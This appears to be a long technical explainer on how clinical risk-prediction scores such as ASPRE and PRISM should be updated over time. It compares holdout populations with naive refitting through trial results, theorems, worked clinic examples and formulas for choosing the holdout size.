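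A natural holdout is more promising. If some doctors never adopted ASPRE, their patients received usual care without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept these patients as a holdout if their covariates are typical of the whole population and their doctors behave as other doctors would without the score. The second condition is harder to check. Doctors who ignore a new score may also be slower to adopt new treatments, or they may be specialists who already know their patients' risks well. Records from before the score's launch can help. If the condition holds, patients with the same covariates should have had similar treatment and outcomes in that period, whether or not their doctors later adopted the score.

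### Measuring whether the score helps

Chislett and colleagues point out that a random holdout can also measure the effect of a score. The held-out people serve as a control group, and the difference in outcomes between them and everyone else is the effect of using the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid H=0] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid H=1] = \mathbb{E}[g(X) - f(X)]$$

In the aspirin example, the difference is 11% minus 18%, so using the score prevents 70 cases per thousand women. If scores leaked into the holdout, the score would look less effective than it is. If people volunteered for the holdout, the comparison would mix the score's effect with the differences between volunteers and everyone else.

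The Welsh trial of PRISM, called PRISMATIC, made this kind of comparison. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) report it in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*. They invited all 77 general practices in one health board, and 32 volunteered, with 230,099 patients whom the team could analyse. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice started without the score and 11 groups of practices received it in a random order. The practices still waiting acted as a temporary holdout. Evans and colleagues explain that this design limits contamination between practices and avoids demoralising those that would otherwise never get the software.

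Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions rose by 1%, measured on a logarithmic scale that reduces the influence of patients with very many admissions. The adjusted difference was about five extra admissions per 1,000 patients a year, compared with a rate of about 160 without PRISM. Time in hospital and visits to emergency departments each rose by 3%, and the cost to the health service rose by £76 per patient per year. They found no evidence of a difference in deaths.

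For the two highest-risk groups, the direction of the effect depends on the scale. In the top group, average admissions fell from 3.48 to 3.30 a year, but the adjusted logarithmic measure rose.

Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM drew doctors' attention to unmet needs and made them more willing to admit patients. One doctor told Evans and colleagues that the practice had brought people in to plan their care and "ended up admitting them" because they looked unwell. If this is right, risk with PRISM in use was slightly higher than baseline risk, and a naive refit would have overstated baseline risk. A team therefore cannot assume that using a score meant to prevent an outcome will make that outcome less common.

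The trial measured the combined effect of the PRISM software, training and payments for reviewing high-risk patients in practices that had volunteered, so it did not isolate the effect of the score. Practices did not have to start the reviews until they had PRISM. Most used it mainly to qualify for the payment, and the average practice logged in only about eight times. The reported confidence interval for the rise, 1.0% to 1.3%, may be too narrow. The statistical model allowed for differences between practices in their usual admission rates, but the paper does not mention allowing for differences in how they responded to PRISM.

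Snooks and colleagues also used the waiting period to check the score itself. Among 51,600 patients who had an early PRISM score and had spent long enough in a waiting practice, PRISM had an AUROC of 0.749. It underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for those at the lowest risk. A safe refit requires data like these, from patients whose doctors could not yet see the score, but the team used them only to test PRISM.

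The Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah created an individually randomised holdout for a similar purpose. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days. In January and February 2020, the team randomly assigned 633 patients to a "hold out" group, used to measure the model's accuracy, and 603 to a group whose high-risk predictions went to a clinical expert for review. About 7% of the patients in the study visited an emergency department, which suggests that fewer than 50 in the holdout group did, too few to refit a model with many variables. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted even this short follow-up, and the model's positive predictive value was lower for patients whose follow-up overlapped with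 the pandemic.

No health system appears to have published a refit based on a holdout population, and Chislett and colleagues say the method is not yet standard. When the SPARRA team developed version 4, it had neither a holdout population nor a precedent, so it started from a naive refit. The team would have had to start withholding scores at least a year earlier to have a full year of outcomes from a holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, some of whom worked on SPARRA, now advise teams to plan how they will update a score before anyone starts using it.

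## What each strategy costs over several updates

A holdout population has a disadvantage in every epoch, because the people in it go without the score. Leaving the score unchanged or refitting it naively also has a disadvantage, but it is harder to see. An invented clinic lets us compare the three strategies.

The clinic sees 10,000 patients per epoch. Group A has 1,000 patients with a baseline risk of 40%. Group B also has 1,000 patients, whose risk was 5% when the team fitted the first version of the score but has since risen to 40%. The other 8,000 stay at 5%. Doctors treat everyone who scores 25% or more and nobody else, and treatment halves a patient's risk. Nobody received the treatment before the score existed, so baseline risk and untreated risk are the same here.

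Group B's risk rises at the start of epoch 1, and the team refits the score at the end of that epoch. The table shows the expected number of events in groups A and B from then on.

| Strategy | Epoch 2 (A + B) | Epoch 3 (A + B) | Total in each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 200 + 400 | 200 + 400 | 600 |
| Naive refitting | 400 + 200 | 200 + 400 | 600 |
| 10% holdout | 220 + 220 | 220 + 220 | 440 |
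| Perfect knowledge of baseline risk | 200 + 200 | 200 + 200 | 400 |

Without an update, group B keeps its score of 5%, so doctors never treat it. Naive refitting changes which group goes untreated at each update. In epoch 1, doctors treat group A, whose risk falls to 20%, while untreated group B has a risk of 40%. The refit score is therefore 20% for A and 40% for B, so doctors stop treating A and start treating B, and the next refit reverses this. As many events occur as if the team had never updated the score.

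The holdout takes 100 patients from each group. These patients go untreated and have 40 events per group, while the other 900 in each group are treated and have 180. The remaining 8,000 patients never qualify for treatment, so they have 400 events under every strategy.

In epoch 1, the holdout withholds treatment from 100 patients in group A, which adds 20 events, and the improved score does not arrive until epoch 2. By the end of epoch 2, the clinic has had 140 fewer events than it would have had under either of the other strategies. In later epochs, the holdout would remain worthwhile as long as the team held out less than half of all patients. In a real clinic, the holdout might add fewer events, since some held-out patients could get the treatment anyway.

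### The general result

In the version of their paper that the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published in 2025, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that a holdout beats the other strategies under much more general conditions, provided that the population is large enough. They compare five strategies:

- Holdout: the team fits each new version to people held out late in the previous epoch.
- No update: the team keeps the first version throughout.
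- Naive update: the team fits each new version to people whose doctors were using the old one.
- "Alternative": any other method whose estimates of baseline risk would still be wrong, on average over time, even with unlimited data.
- Oracle: the team can observe people's outcomes under baseline risk without withholding the score from anyone, but it updates on the same timetable as everyone else.

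They measure cost in excess adverse events. If $g(x;\rho)$ is the risk when doctors see the score $\rho$, the expected cost per person is

$$c(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[g(X;\rho) - g(X;f)]$$

The second term is the risk when doctors see the true baseline risk, so a perfect score produces no excess events. In the clinic, there are 200 excess events per epoch with no update or naive refitting, and 40 with the holdout.

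Giving someone no score adds, on average, $k_1 = \mathbb{E}[f(X) - g(X;f)]$ expected events. If nobody in the clinic had a score, groups A and B would have 800 events instead of 400. The additional 400 events across 10,000 patients give $k_1 = 0.04$, so holding out 1,000 patients adds 40 expected events.

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Baseline risk drifts by more than a negligible amount, in a way that nobody can predict.
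- Drift is gradual, both in the mix of patients and in the risk of patients with given covariates.
- More data makes the score more accurate. With $n$ people in the training data, its squared error is at most proportional to $1/n$, apart from error due to drift.
- A perfect score would prevent some events, so $k_1$ is above zero.
- The cost of a score is proportional to its squared error as an estimate of baseline risk: $c(\rho) = k_2\,\mathbb{E}[(\rho(X)-f(X))^2]$.
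- People arrive at a steady average rate of $N$ per unit of time, and the team holds out the same number in each epoch.

Theorem 3.1 puts an upper limit on the cost of the holdout strategy over a period $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{holdout}}] \le \delta N T k_2(2\alpha+\alpha^2) + \delta^{-1}O(N^a) + O(N^{a+\varepsilon}) + O(N^{1-a})$$

Here $\delta$ is the length of an epoch, and $\alpha$ is the fastest rate at which anyone's baseline risk can drift. The number of people held out grows in proportion to $N^a$, and $O(\cdot)$ means "grows no faster than". The four terms come from drift between updates, withholding scores, drift while the team collects its data, and errors from a limited sample. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ sets how long data collection takes. If the update interval is fixed, the best holdout size grows with the square root of $N$.

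If epochs are short enough, the cost of each of the no-update, naive and alternative strategies grows at least in proportion to $N$ (Theorem 3.2).

Theorem 3.3 compares every strategy with the oracle when the update interval $\delta$ is fixed and short. As the population grows, the ratio of the holdout's cost to the oracle's approaches 1, so in a large enough population the loss to held-out people is negligible compared with the cost of drift between updates. For the other strategies, the ratio stays above 1 and grows at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$ as the interval shrinks. An oracle that updates twice as often lets half as much drift build up, which cuts its squared error to about a quarter, but the other strategies have errors that more frequent updating does not remove.

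### An accurate score spoils the next refit

The main idea of the proof is that the more events a score prevents, the more misleading the next set of records will be. Suppose the clinic obtains an accurate score for both groups. Doctors treat all 2,000 patients and there are 400 events, the fewest possible. But the records now show a risk of 20% in both groups. If the team refits the score on these records, doctors treat nobody and there are 800 events. The average over the two epochs is 600 events, the same as when the groups took turns being treated.

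To generalise this, let $\Delta$ be the squared error of the score in one epoch. The cost per person in that epoch is $k_2\Delta$. From the definition of cost, the score lowers average risk by

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)-g(X;\rho)] = k_1 - k_2\Delta$$

An accurate score has a small $\Delta$ and so lowers risk by nearly the full $k_1$. A naive refit estimates $g$, so on average it falls short of $f$ by this same amount. The average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average error, so the refit's squared error is at least $(k_1-k_2\Delta)^2$. Ignoring small corrections for drift and sampling error, the cost per person over the two epochs is therefore at least

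$$k_2\left[\Delta + (k_1-k_2\Delta)^2\right]$$

This is never zero. If the first score is perfect, $\Delta$ is zero but $k_1^2$ remains. The second term is zero only when $\Delta = k_1/k_2$, and a score that inaccurate prevents no events on average. An even less accurate score does more harm than having no score, and the cost of the first epoch alone is then enough to prove the theorem. Each pair of epochs has at least a fixed cost per person, so the total cost grows in proportion to the population.

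The proof for the "alternative" strategies is much shorter, because they are defined as methods with an error that never goes away. Such an error adds some loss for every person scored, so the total loss must grow with $N$. This result applies to every method without a holdout only if all of them have such an error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue separately that this is essentially unavoidable, but they do not prove it as a theorem.

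### Why baseline risk cannot be recovered from risk in use

Their argument starts from what a team can observe without a holdout: people's covariates, the scores their doctors saw, and the outcomes that followed. The team can learn $g$ from these data, but different baseline risks can lead to the same $g$.

The assumptions about cost do provide some information, because they link accuracy to the number of events prevented:

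$$k_2\,\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-\rho(X))^2] = k_1 - \mathbb{E}[f(X)-g(X;\rho)]$$

But this is a single equation about averages, and the team needs a separate value of $f$ for every kind of patient. Take two groups of equal size that both score 30% and both have an observed risk of 20%. Their baseline risks could be 40% and 30%, or 30% and 40%. In both cases the average squared error is 0.005 and the average reduction in risk is 15 percentage points, so the team cannot use the equation to tell which case is true, even if it knows $k_1$ and $k_2$ exactly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show a general way to construct many such alternatives.

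Old data do not solve the problem, because they do not show how baseline risk has drifted since they were collected. Treatment records are more promising, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that baseline risk might sometimes be recoverable from them. But the records would have to show which treatments the score had prompted, and a doctor's decision often has several causes. Even then, the clinic would have no untreated patients from group A in epoch 1 to compare with the treated ones.

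### The simulation

To illustrate the theory, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 people at each of 50 time points and updated the score every ten time points. Risk depended on 22 recorded covariates similar to those in ASPRE and on one unrecorded covariate, which the score did not include. The influence of these covariates drifted smoothly and at random. At each time point, the simulated doctors intervened on the 10% of people with the highest scores, which lowered the values of their covariates, including the unrecorded one.

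For the holdout strategy, the team withheld scores from half or all of the people present at the last time point of each epoch (100,000 or 200,000 people), but this was only 5% or 10% of those scored over the epoch.

With no update, costs grew as baseline risk drifted away from the original score. With naive refitting, they rose sharply because of the effects of intervention. With a holdout, costs stayed low except for a spike at the end of each epoch, when the people held out went without scores. Costs under naive refitting sometimes fell during an epoch, but only because baseline risk happened to drift towards the score's mistaken estimates.

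Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also simulated a strategy that might seem to make a holdout unnecessary. They recorded whether each person had received an intervention because of the score and added this to the model as a covariate. When calculating new scores, they set the covariate to the same value for everyone so that past treatment would not lower anyone's score. They plot the cost of this strategy but do not discuss it or report a number for it.

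This approach could fail because the simulated doctors treated everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it, so people with the same recorded covariates at the same time were either all treated or all untreated. The model could separate the effect of treatment from the effect of being high-risk only by assuming that risk follows the same formula on both sides of the cut-off. Real doctors are less consistent, but their treated and untreated patients may differ in ways that aren't recorded.

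The simulation satisfies the theorems' assumptions by design, though it uses a looser version of the one about squared error. It therefore shows how the strategies behave when the theory applies, but not whether the theory applies to a real health service.

### Does cost follow squared error?

The argument's most important assumption is that cost is proportional to squared error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues justify it by imagining a graph of a patient's expected cost against the score their doctor sees. They assume that the cost is lowest when the score equals baseline risk, and that the curve is about equally steep for everyone. If the curve is smooth, it is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so small errors add a cost proportional to their square.

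The theorems still hold, with modified growth rates, if cost only has to lie between two multiples of powers of the squared error. (Theorem 3.3 also requires cost to depend on squared error alone.) In the simulation, which uses this looser condition, costs for the same squared error could differ by a factor of nearly six.

But even the looser version fails when treatment depends on a threshold. The curve is no longer smooth, and an error in the score matters only if it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold. In the clinic, for example, a score of 26% for group A would be just as good as the correct 40%, because both fall on the same side. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues derive a separate cost formula for this case.

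The two failing strategies in the clinic also have very different squared errors. Without an update, the score for group B is wrong by 35 percentage points, and the average squared error across all patients is 0.012. With naive refitting, one group's score is wrong by 20 points, and the average squared error is 0.004. If harm were proportional to squared error, naive refitting would do a third as much harm as not updating, but both strategies lead to 200 extra events.

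A lower threshold would even make naive refitting the better strategy. Suppose doctors treat everyone who scores 15% or more. After the first refit, group A scores 20% and group B scores 40%, so doctors treat both. After the next refit, both groups score 20%, so doctors still treat both. The clinic has 400 events in every epoch, the same as with perfect knowledge, compared with 440 under the holdout strategy. The scores understate baseline risk by half, but this does no harm as long as doctors use them only to decide who crosses the threshold. Theorem 3.2 does not apply here, because a score can be inaccurate without leading to more events.

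The definition of cost also leaves out treatment itself. If a score flagged all 10,000 patients, doctors would treat everyone and events would fall from 800 to 600. The theory assumes that no score can do better than perfect knowledge, but this one would. That assumption makes sense only if treatment is scarce or has harms of its own.

Limited treatment capacity can also remove the difference between the strategies. In the first table, doctors treat 1,000 patients per epoch with no update or naive refitting, 1,800 with the holdout and 2,000 with perfect knowledge. If the clinic could treat only 1,000, every strategy would result in 600 events, because groups A and B have the same baseline risk and benefit equally from treatment. The holdout's advantage here comes entirely from finding more people to treat. A better estimate could still help a clinic with limited capacity if some patients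 needed treatment more than others.

### Large populations on a fixed timetable

The holdout's cost can grow more slowly than the population (Theorem 3.2), but only if the team updates more often as the population grows. The costs of the no-update, naive and alternative strategies cannot grow more slowly than the population. If the interval between updates is fixed, the drift term in Theorem 3.1 is proportional to $N$. In an earlier version of the paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a formula for the oracle's cost that includes the same term.

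In the clinic example, the old score misses all of group B in epoch 1, before the first refit. This leads to 200 events, whichever updating strategy the team has chosen. If the clinic were ten times larger, the same delay would lead to 2,000.

The team must shorten its epochs as the population grows to make the cost grow more slowly. The slowest growth rate in Theorem 3.1 is $N^{2/3}$. At that rate, a health service eight times as large would update twice as often and hold out twice as many people each time, and the upper bound on its cost would be about four times as high instead of eight.

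This has practical limits. Their plan for ASPRE has a five-year interval between updates, regardless of the number of pregnancies. A team could release a new version every month, but pre-eclampsia can take about six months to appear after the first scan, so each version would rely on data at least that old. Drift during those months would again cause harm in proportion to the size of the population. Regulation may also limit how often a team can update. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the European Union requires fresh approval for each update, while the US approach allows updates without it.

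On a fixed timetable, the holdout also has an error that more data cannot remove. It stays out of the "alternative" category only because this error would shrink if the team updated more often. Theorem 3.3 is therefore the more useful result for most health services, because it shows that a holdout does about as well as any team could on the same timetable, if the population is large enough. This conclusion would fail if the model had the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relation is curved. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that the holdout's cost would then grow in proportion to $N$ however often the team updated, but they expect it to remain closer to the oracle's cost than the other strategies' costs would.

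### Little drift or few patients

If there is no drift, leaving a well-fitted score alone is the best strategy. Suppose group B had stayed at 5%, with the threshold back at 25%. Without an update, groups A and B would have 250 events per epoch, the same as with perfect knowledge. A 10% holdout would raise this to 270. Naive refitting would alternate between 450 and 250, an average of 350, because it would still give group A a low score whenever treatment had reduced the group's events.

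A small amount of drift may not justify a holdout either. A 10% holdout would prevent more events than it caused only if more than about 111 patients in group B had drifted to 40%. This calculation assumes a new holdout in every epoch. If the drift happened only once, the team could hold people out once, refit the score, and keep the new version. A team may also want to update the score for other reasons, such as a better algorithm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout in that case too, because a naive refit would still learn the effects of the old score.

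The theorems describe what happens as the population becomes very large, so a small hospital cannot rely on them. If the clinic in the original example, where all of group B drifts, had only 500 patients, groups A and B would have 50 patients each, and a 10% holdout would contain only five from each group. If fewer than two of those five have the event, which happens about a third of the time, the group's new score is below 25% and doctors stop treating the group. The clinic would average about 28 events per epoch, compared with 30 with no update and 20 with perfect knowledge. In the clinic of 10,000, the holdout contains 100 patients from each group, and the chance of this mistake is less than one in a thousand. The holdout there avoids 160 of the 200 events that better information could prevent, compared with about two of ten in the small clinic.

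For a small population, the proof guarantees only a small number of extra events from naive refitting. With $k_1 = 0.04$, as in the clinic, and an invented value of 2 for $k_2$, the lower limit is 32 extra events over two epochs of 10,000 people. Withholding scores from 1,000 people in each epoch would cause 80. Naive refitting may cause far more than 32, but the theorem does not guarantee it. With a million people per epoch, the lower limit rises to 3,200. If the holdout grows with the square root of the population, to 10,000 people per epoch, withholding their scores would cause 800 extra events over the two epochs. Sampling error and drift would add to the holdout's total.

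## How many people to hold out

Holding out more people exposes more of them to the risk of going without a score, but it also makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh the two with a single cost function:

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people seen in an epoch and $n$ is the number held out. The expected cost per person is $k_1$ for those held out and $k_2(n)$ for everyone else, where $k_2(n)$ depends on how many people the score was trained on. The cost can be a count of events, a sum of money, or a mixture of the two.

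$k_1$ and $k_2$ have slightly different meanings here than in the theorems about updating strategies, where $k_1$ was only the extra harm of having no score and $k_2$ was a fixed multiplier. Here both include the events that would happen even with a perfect score. These events add the same amount per person to both, so including them doesn't change the best value of $n$.

The people held out in one epoch provide the training data for the next epoch's score, so the formula also assumes that the next epoch will have about as many people and a holdout of about the same size.

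### The minimum in the clinic

In the invented clinic of 10,000 patients, treatment halves the 40% baseline risk of groups A and B (1,000 patients each), and doctors treat at a score of 25% or more. A 1% holdout takes ten patients from each group, and the group's new score is the share of those ten who have the event. If two or fewer do, the score is below 25% and doctors stop treating the group. The binomial distribution gives this a probability of 16.7%, so the expected number of events in each group is

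$$10 \times 0.4 + 990 \times (0.2 + 0.167 \times 0.2) \approx 235$$

or about 470 in the two groups together. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Share held out | Held out from each group | Chance that doctors stop treating a group | Expected events (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16.7% | 470 |
| 2% | 20 | 5.1% | 428 |
| 4% | 40 | 1.6% | 422 |
| 10% | 100 | under 0.1% | 440 |
| 20% | 200 | almost none | 480 |

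The best holdout size is about 4%. Above that, the score is already reliable enough, and each extra held-out patient in these groups adds 0.2 expected events.

### When there is a single best size

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the cost function has exactly one minimum, somewhere between holding out nobody and holding out everyone, under four conditions:

- Held-out people fare the same however many of them there are, so $k_1$ is constant.
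- More training data always makes the score more useful, so $k_2(n)$ falls as $n$ rises.
- A score trained on very few people is worse than no score, and one trained on enough people is better.
- Returns diminish, so each additional person improves the score by less than the one before.

The proof looks at the slope of the cost function:

$$\ell'(n) = \big(k_1 - k_2(n)\big) + k_2'(n)\,(N-n)$$

If nobody is held out, using a score would be worse than having none, so $k_1 - k_2(n)$ is negative. The second term of the slope is also negative, because more data lowers $k_2(n)$, so total cost falls at first. If everyone is held out, the second term is zero and the first is positive, so total cost is rising. Diminishing returns make the slope increase throughout, so it crosses zero only once.

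The clinic does not quite meet these conditions. Holding out 25 patients from each group leads to about 439 events, more than the 428 from holding out 20, because treatment starts at a score of 25%. Five events among 20 patients give a score of exactly 25%, but six among 25 give only 24%. A sharp threshold can produce small increases like this without hiding the overall minimum.

Larger departures happen too. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves, which show how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. About 14% of the curves significantly broke the usual pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression and 3.0% for random forests, but 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. The curves measure prediction error, not harm to patients, so these figures are only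 a rough guide to how often a holdout's cost function will depart from its expected shape.

One common irregularity is a peak, where error falls, rises and then falls again as training records are added. For the Fisher classifier, a classical method, error peaks when there are as many training records as covariates. A holdout of several thousand people would be well past that point for a score with a few dozen covariates.

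Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that a best holdout size still exists under weaker conditions, but the curve may then have several local minima. This can happen, for example, when a score based only on expert opinion is already better than no score. Holding people out is still worthwhile in that case if the training data would improve the score enough to outweigh the losses from holding them out.

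### The square-root rule

The best size has a simple formula if the score's excess cost is inversely proportional to the number of people it was trained on. Let $c$ be the cost per person with a perfect score, and let $a$ measure how much the cost rises when data are scarce:

$$k_2(n) = c + \frac{a}{n}$$

Substituting this into the cost function gives

$$\ell(n) = cN + (k_1 - c)\,n + \frac{aN}{n} - a$$

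Setting the slope to zero gives $k_1 - c = aN/n^2$, so the best size is

$$n_* = \sqrt{\frac{aN}{k_1 - c}}$$

A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so each person is half as likely to be in it. At the best size, the harm from withholding scores, $(k_1-c)n$, equals the harm from inaccurate scores, $aN/n$. If a team expects one harm to be much larger than the other, it has probably chosen the wrong size.

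The square-root rule depends on how quickly errors fall as the holdout grows. In the clinic, the chance of a wrong treatment decision falls much faster than $1/n$ because the true risk of 40% is far from the threshold. If the clinic were ten times larger, the square-root rule would raise the holdout from 40 to about 126 patients per group, but the binomial calculation gives only about 80.

### Estimating the cost of a less accurate score

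A team usually knows $N$ and can estimate $k_1$ from the outcomes of people who had no score, either in the previous holdout or in the data used to build the first version. Estimating $k_2(n)$ is harder because it requires knowing the cost of scores that nobody has used.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues start with a learning curve. They take records from people without a score, fit the model to a random sample of, say, 1,000, and measure the error on the remaining records. They repeat this many times and at many sample sizes.

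The team must then convert error into cost. If cost rises linearly with squared error, as the theorems assume, the team needs only a few direct estimates of cost to find how steeply it rises. It could get these by giving some patients scores from a model deliberately trained on less data, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and ethically doubtful. The team could instead use expert opinion or outside evidence.

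When doctors treat everyone above a threshold, there is a more direct method. Suppose that an event costs $\gamma_y$, treatment costs $\gamma_i$, and treatment multiplies a patient's risk by $\alpha$. Treating someone with baseline risk $f(x)$ saves $\gamma_y(1-\alpha)f(x)$ and costs $\gamma_i$. A score that puts this patient on the wrong side of the best threshold therefore wastes

$$\big|\gamma_y(1-\alpha)f(x) - \gamma_i\big|$$

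and a score that puts them on the right side wastes nothing. For example, let an event cost 100 units and treatment 10, and let treatment halve the risk. The best threshold is 20%. Missing a patient whose risk is 40% wastes 10 units, but missing one whose risk is 21% wastes only half a unit. Adding up these losses over the patients whom a score misclassifies gives $k_2(n)$ without any assumption about squared error.

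All of this describes the learning curve as it was when the team collected the records. The team has to assume that drift will not greatly change the best size before the next holdout begins.

### Two ways to find the minimum

Estimating $k_2(n)$ at every possible size could take a long time, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer two algorithms that need relatively few estimates.

The parametric algorithm assumes that the cost follows a power law:

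$$k_2(n) = a n^{-b} + c$$

The algorithm fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to estimates at a few holdout sizes and calculates the best size. It then chooses the next size to test by calculating which new estimate would most narrow the confidence interval around that best size. The test sizes tend to be widely spread because the algorithm has to estimate the shape of the whole curve.

The emulation algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth curve. The model starts from a power law, departs from it where the estimates do, and measures how uncertain the curve is between tested sizes. At each step, the algorithm tests the size with the greatest expected improvement on the lowest cost found so far. It stops when no size has an expected improvement above a chosen threshold. Most of the sizes it tests are close to the one with the lowest cost.

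Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compared the algorithms on invented cost curves for 100,000 people. When the curve followed a power law, the emulator's estimates of the best size were more scattered than the parametric algorithm's, but this mattered little because costs were similar over a wide range of sizes. When the curve had a second dip, the emulator found both dips, while the parametric algorithm gave a size between them, where the cost was much higher than at the best size.

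If the data cannot rule out that $c$ is greater than $k_1$, the score may never be better than no score, and the parametric confidence interval has no clear meaning. For the emulator, the team must choose how smooth the curve should be. The emulator can also stop too soon after a single estimate that is low by chance, so the team should retest any size that looks promising. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest running both algorithms when the shape of the curve is uncertain and preferring the emulator if they disagree.

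### The ASPRE calculation

Their main application is the five-year plan for ASPRE, so $N$ is the 400,000 pregnancies in each epoch. The cost is the number of pre-eclampsia cases. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk, with or without a score, and that the score only improves the choice of women.

To estimate $k_1$, they used a study in which 239 of roughly 8,800 women developed pre-eclampsia. Doctors following national guidelines instead of ASPRE would have included about 20% of these cases in their top 10% of women. Without aspirin, the risk would be 5.4% in that group and 2.4% among the rest. If aspirin leaves 37% of the risk, then

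$$k_1 = 0.9 \times 2.39\% + 0.1 \times 5.39\% \times 0.37 \approx 2.354\%$$

The paper mistakenly says that aspirin cuts the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but its calculation uses 37%, which agrees with the trial results. In *Aspirin versus Placebo in Pregnancies at High Risk for Preterm Preeclampsia*, Rolnik, Wright and colleagues (2017) found pre-eclampsia in 13 of 798 women given aspirin and 35 of 822 given a placebo, a cut of about 62%. But they counted only cases in which the woman gave birth before 37 weeks, while the holdout calculation applies the same effect to all pre-eclampsia. If aspirin prevents fewer of the later cases, the score is worth less than the calculation assumes.

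The two algorithms gave similar answers:

| | Parametric | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Best holdout size | 12,684 | 13,313 |
| Range | 10,811 to 14,556 | 9,210 to 17,619 |
| Expected cases over five years | 8,177 | 8,164 |

The two ranges are not comparable because the parametric range is a 90% confidence interval, while the emulation range contains the holdout sizes that have more than a 10% chance of costing less than the estimated minimum.

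With 12,684 women held out, about 3% of the total, the risk is 2.354% for each of them and 2.034% for everyone else. The holdout therefore adds

$$12{,}684 \times (0.02354 - 0.02034) \approx 41$$

cases among the women in it. If nobody had a score, there would be 400,000 × 2.354%, or about 9,416 cases. The holdout strategy leads to 8,177, about 1,240 fewer. The average risk across all pregnancies is 8,177 divided by 400,000, or 2.044%. (The paper prints the right percentage but divides by 5 million, the whole population of the imagined region.)

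The estimate of 1,240 cases prevented is probably much too high, because the two risks come from different groups of women. In the study behind $k_1$, about 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, and few of them had taken aspirin. For $k_2(n)$, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used an untreated rate of 2.4% from the original ASPRE data. That difference of nearly 0.3 percentage points accounts for most of the 0.32-point gap between held-out and scored women. If both calculations started from 2.4%, the risk without a score would be about 2.11%. The holdout strategy would then prevent about 300 cases instead of 1,240, and the 12,684 women held out would have about ten extra cases instead of 41.

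The learning curve also comes from simulated data. The team did not have the original ASPRE data, so it simulated women with similar covariates and generated their outcomes from a rescaled version of the ASPRE score. It fitted a logistic regression to these data, which performed almost as well as ASPRE. Real risks may not follow such a convenient formula, and a model fitted to real data might need more of it or never become as accurate.

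The calculation also doesn't show that a holdout is better than naive refitting for ASPRE, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not calculate how many cases naive refitting or an unchanged score would lead to. It assumes that aspirin always goes to the 10% of women with the highest scores, so the score only has to rank women correctly. If doctors used a fixed risk threshold instead, calibration would matter too, and the best holdout size could be different.

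### Why it is safer to hold out slightly too many

*ASPRE example*, a worked example published with the team's software, repeats the parametric calculation with a different set of random samples. It gives a best size of 10,271, with an interval of 8,103 to 12,438, and 8,172 expected cases. The fitted curve is

$$k_2(n) = 0.347\,n^{-0.889} + 0.02025$$

From this we can calculate the expected number of cases at other sizes.

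| Women held out | Expected cases over five years | Cases above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,404 | 232 |
| 2,500 | 8,242 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 8,189 | 17 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 8,187 | 15 |
| 40,000 | 8,243 | 71 |

The best holdout sizes from the two runs differ by more than 2,000 women, but on this curve, holding out 12,684 women instead of 10,271 adds only one or two cases in five years.

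Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a larger holdout. Holding out more women than necessary adds at most about one expected case for every 300 extra women. Too small a holdout makes the score worse for hundreds of thousands of women, and the damage grows quickly as the holdout shrinks. Holding out about 9,000 too few women leads to 232 extra cases, compared with 15 from holding out nearly 10,000 too many.

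The advantage is less clear if the team's estimate might be off by a factor rather than by a fixed number of people. Halving the best size adds 17 cases, and doubling it adds 15. A team should not use a very small holdout to be cautious, but this curve gives it little reason to double its best estimate.

Correcting the mismatch between the two groups of women points to a larger holdout. If the risk without a score is 2.11%, withholding the score does less harm, and the best size on this curve is about 21,000.

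The curve also shows how the best holdout size depends on population size. With a quarter as many pregnancies, the best size falls from 10,271 to about 4,900, close to what the square-root rule predicts. The share of women held out rises from 2.6% to 4.9%.

A better model can need a larger holdout. In another simulation, with 5,000 people and a complicated relation between covariates and risk, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues found that a random forest had lower costs than logistic regression at every holdout size, but its best holdout size was larger. This is because a flexible model can keep improving with more data after a simple one has stopped.

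### How this compares with standard sample-size guidance

Guidance on sample size for clinical prediction models covers how many people a team needs for a reliable model. It does not account for harm to the people in the sample, because collecting data for a new model does not normally mean withholding anything from them.

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual criteria for the minimum sample size when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The sample should be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, keep overfitting small, and prevent the model from looking much better on its training data than it really is. A model of diabetic foot ulcers with three predictor parameters and an overall risk of 5.9% needs at least 453 people, of whom 27 have the outcome. A model of acute kidney injury with nine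 parameters and an overall risk of 17.4% needs at least 511 people, of whom 89 have the outcome.

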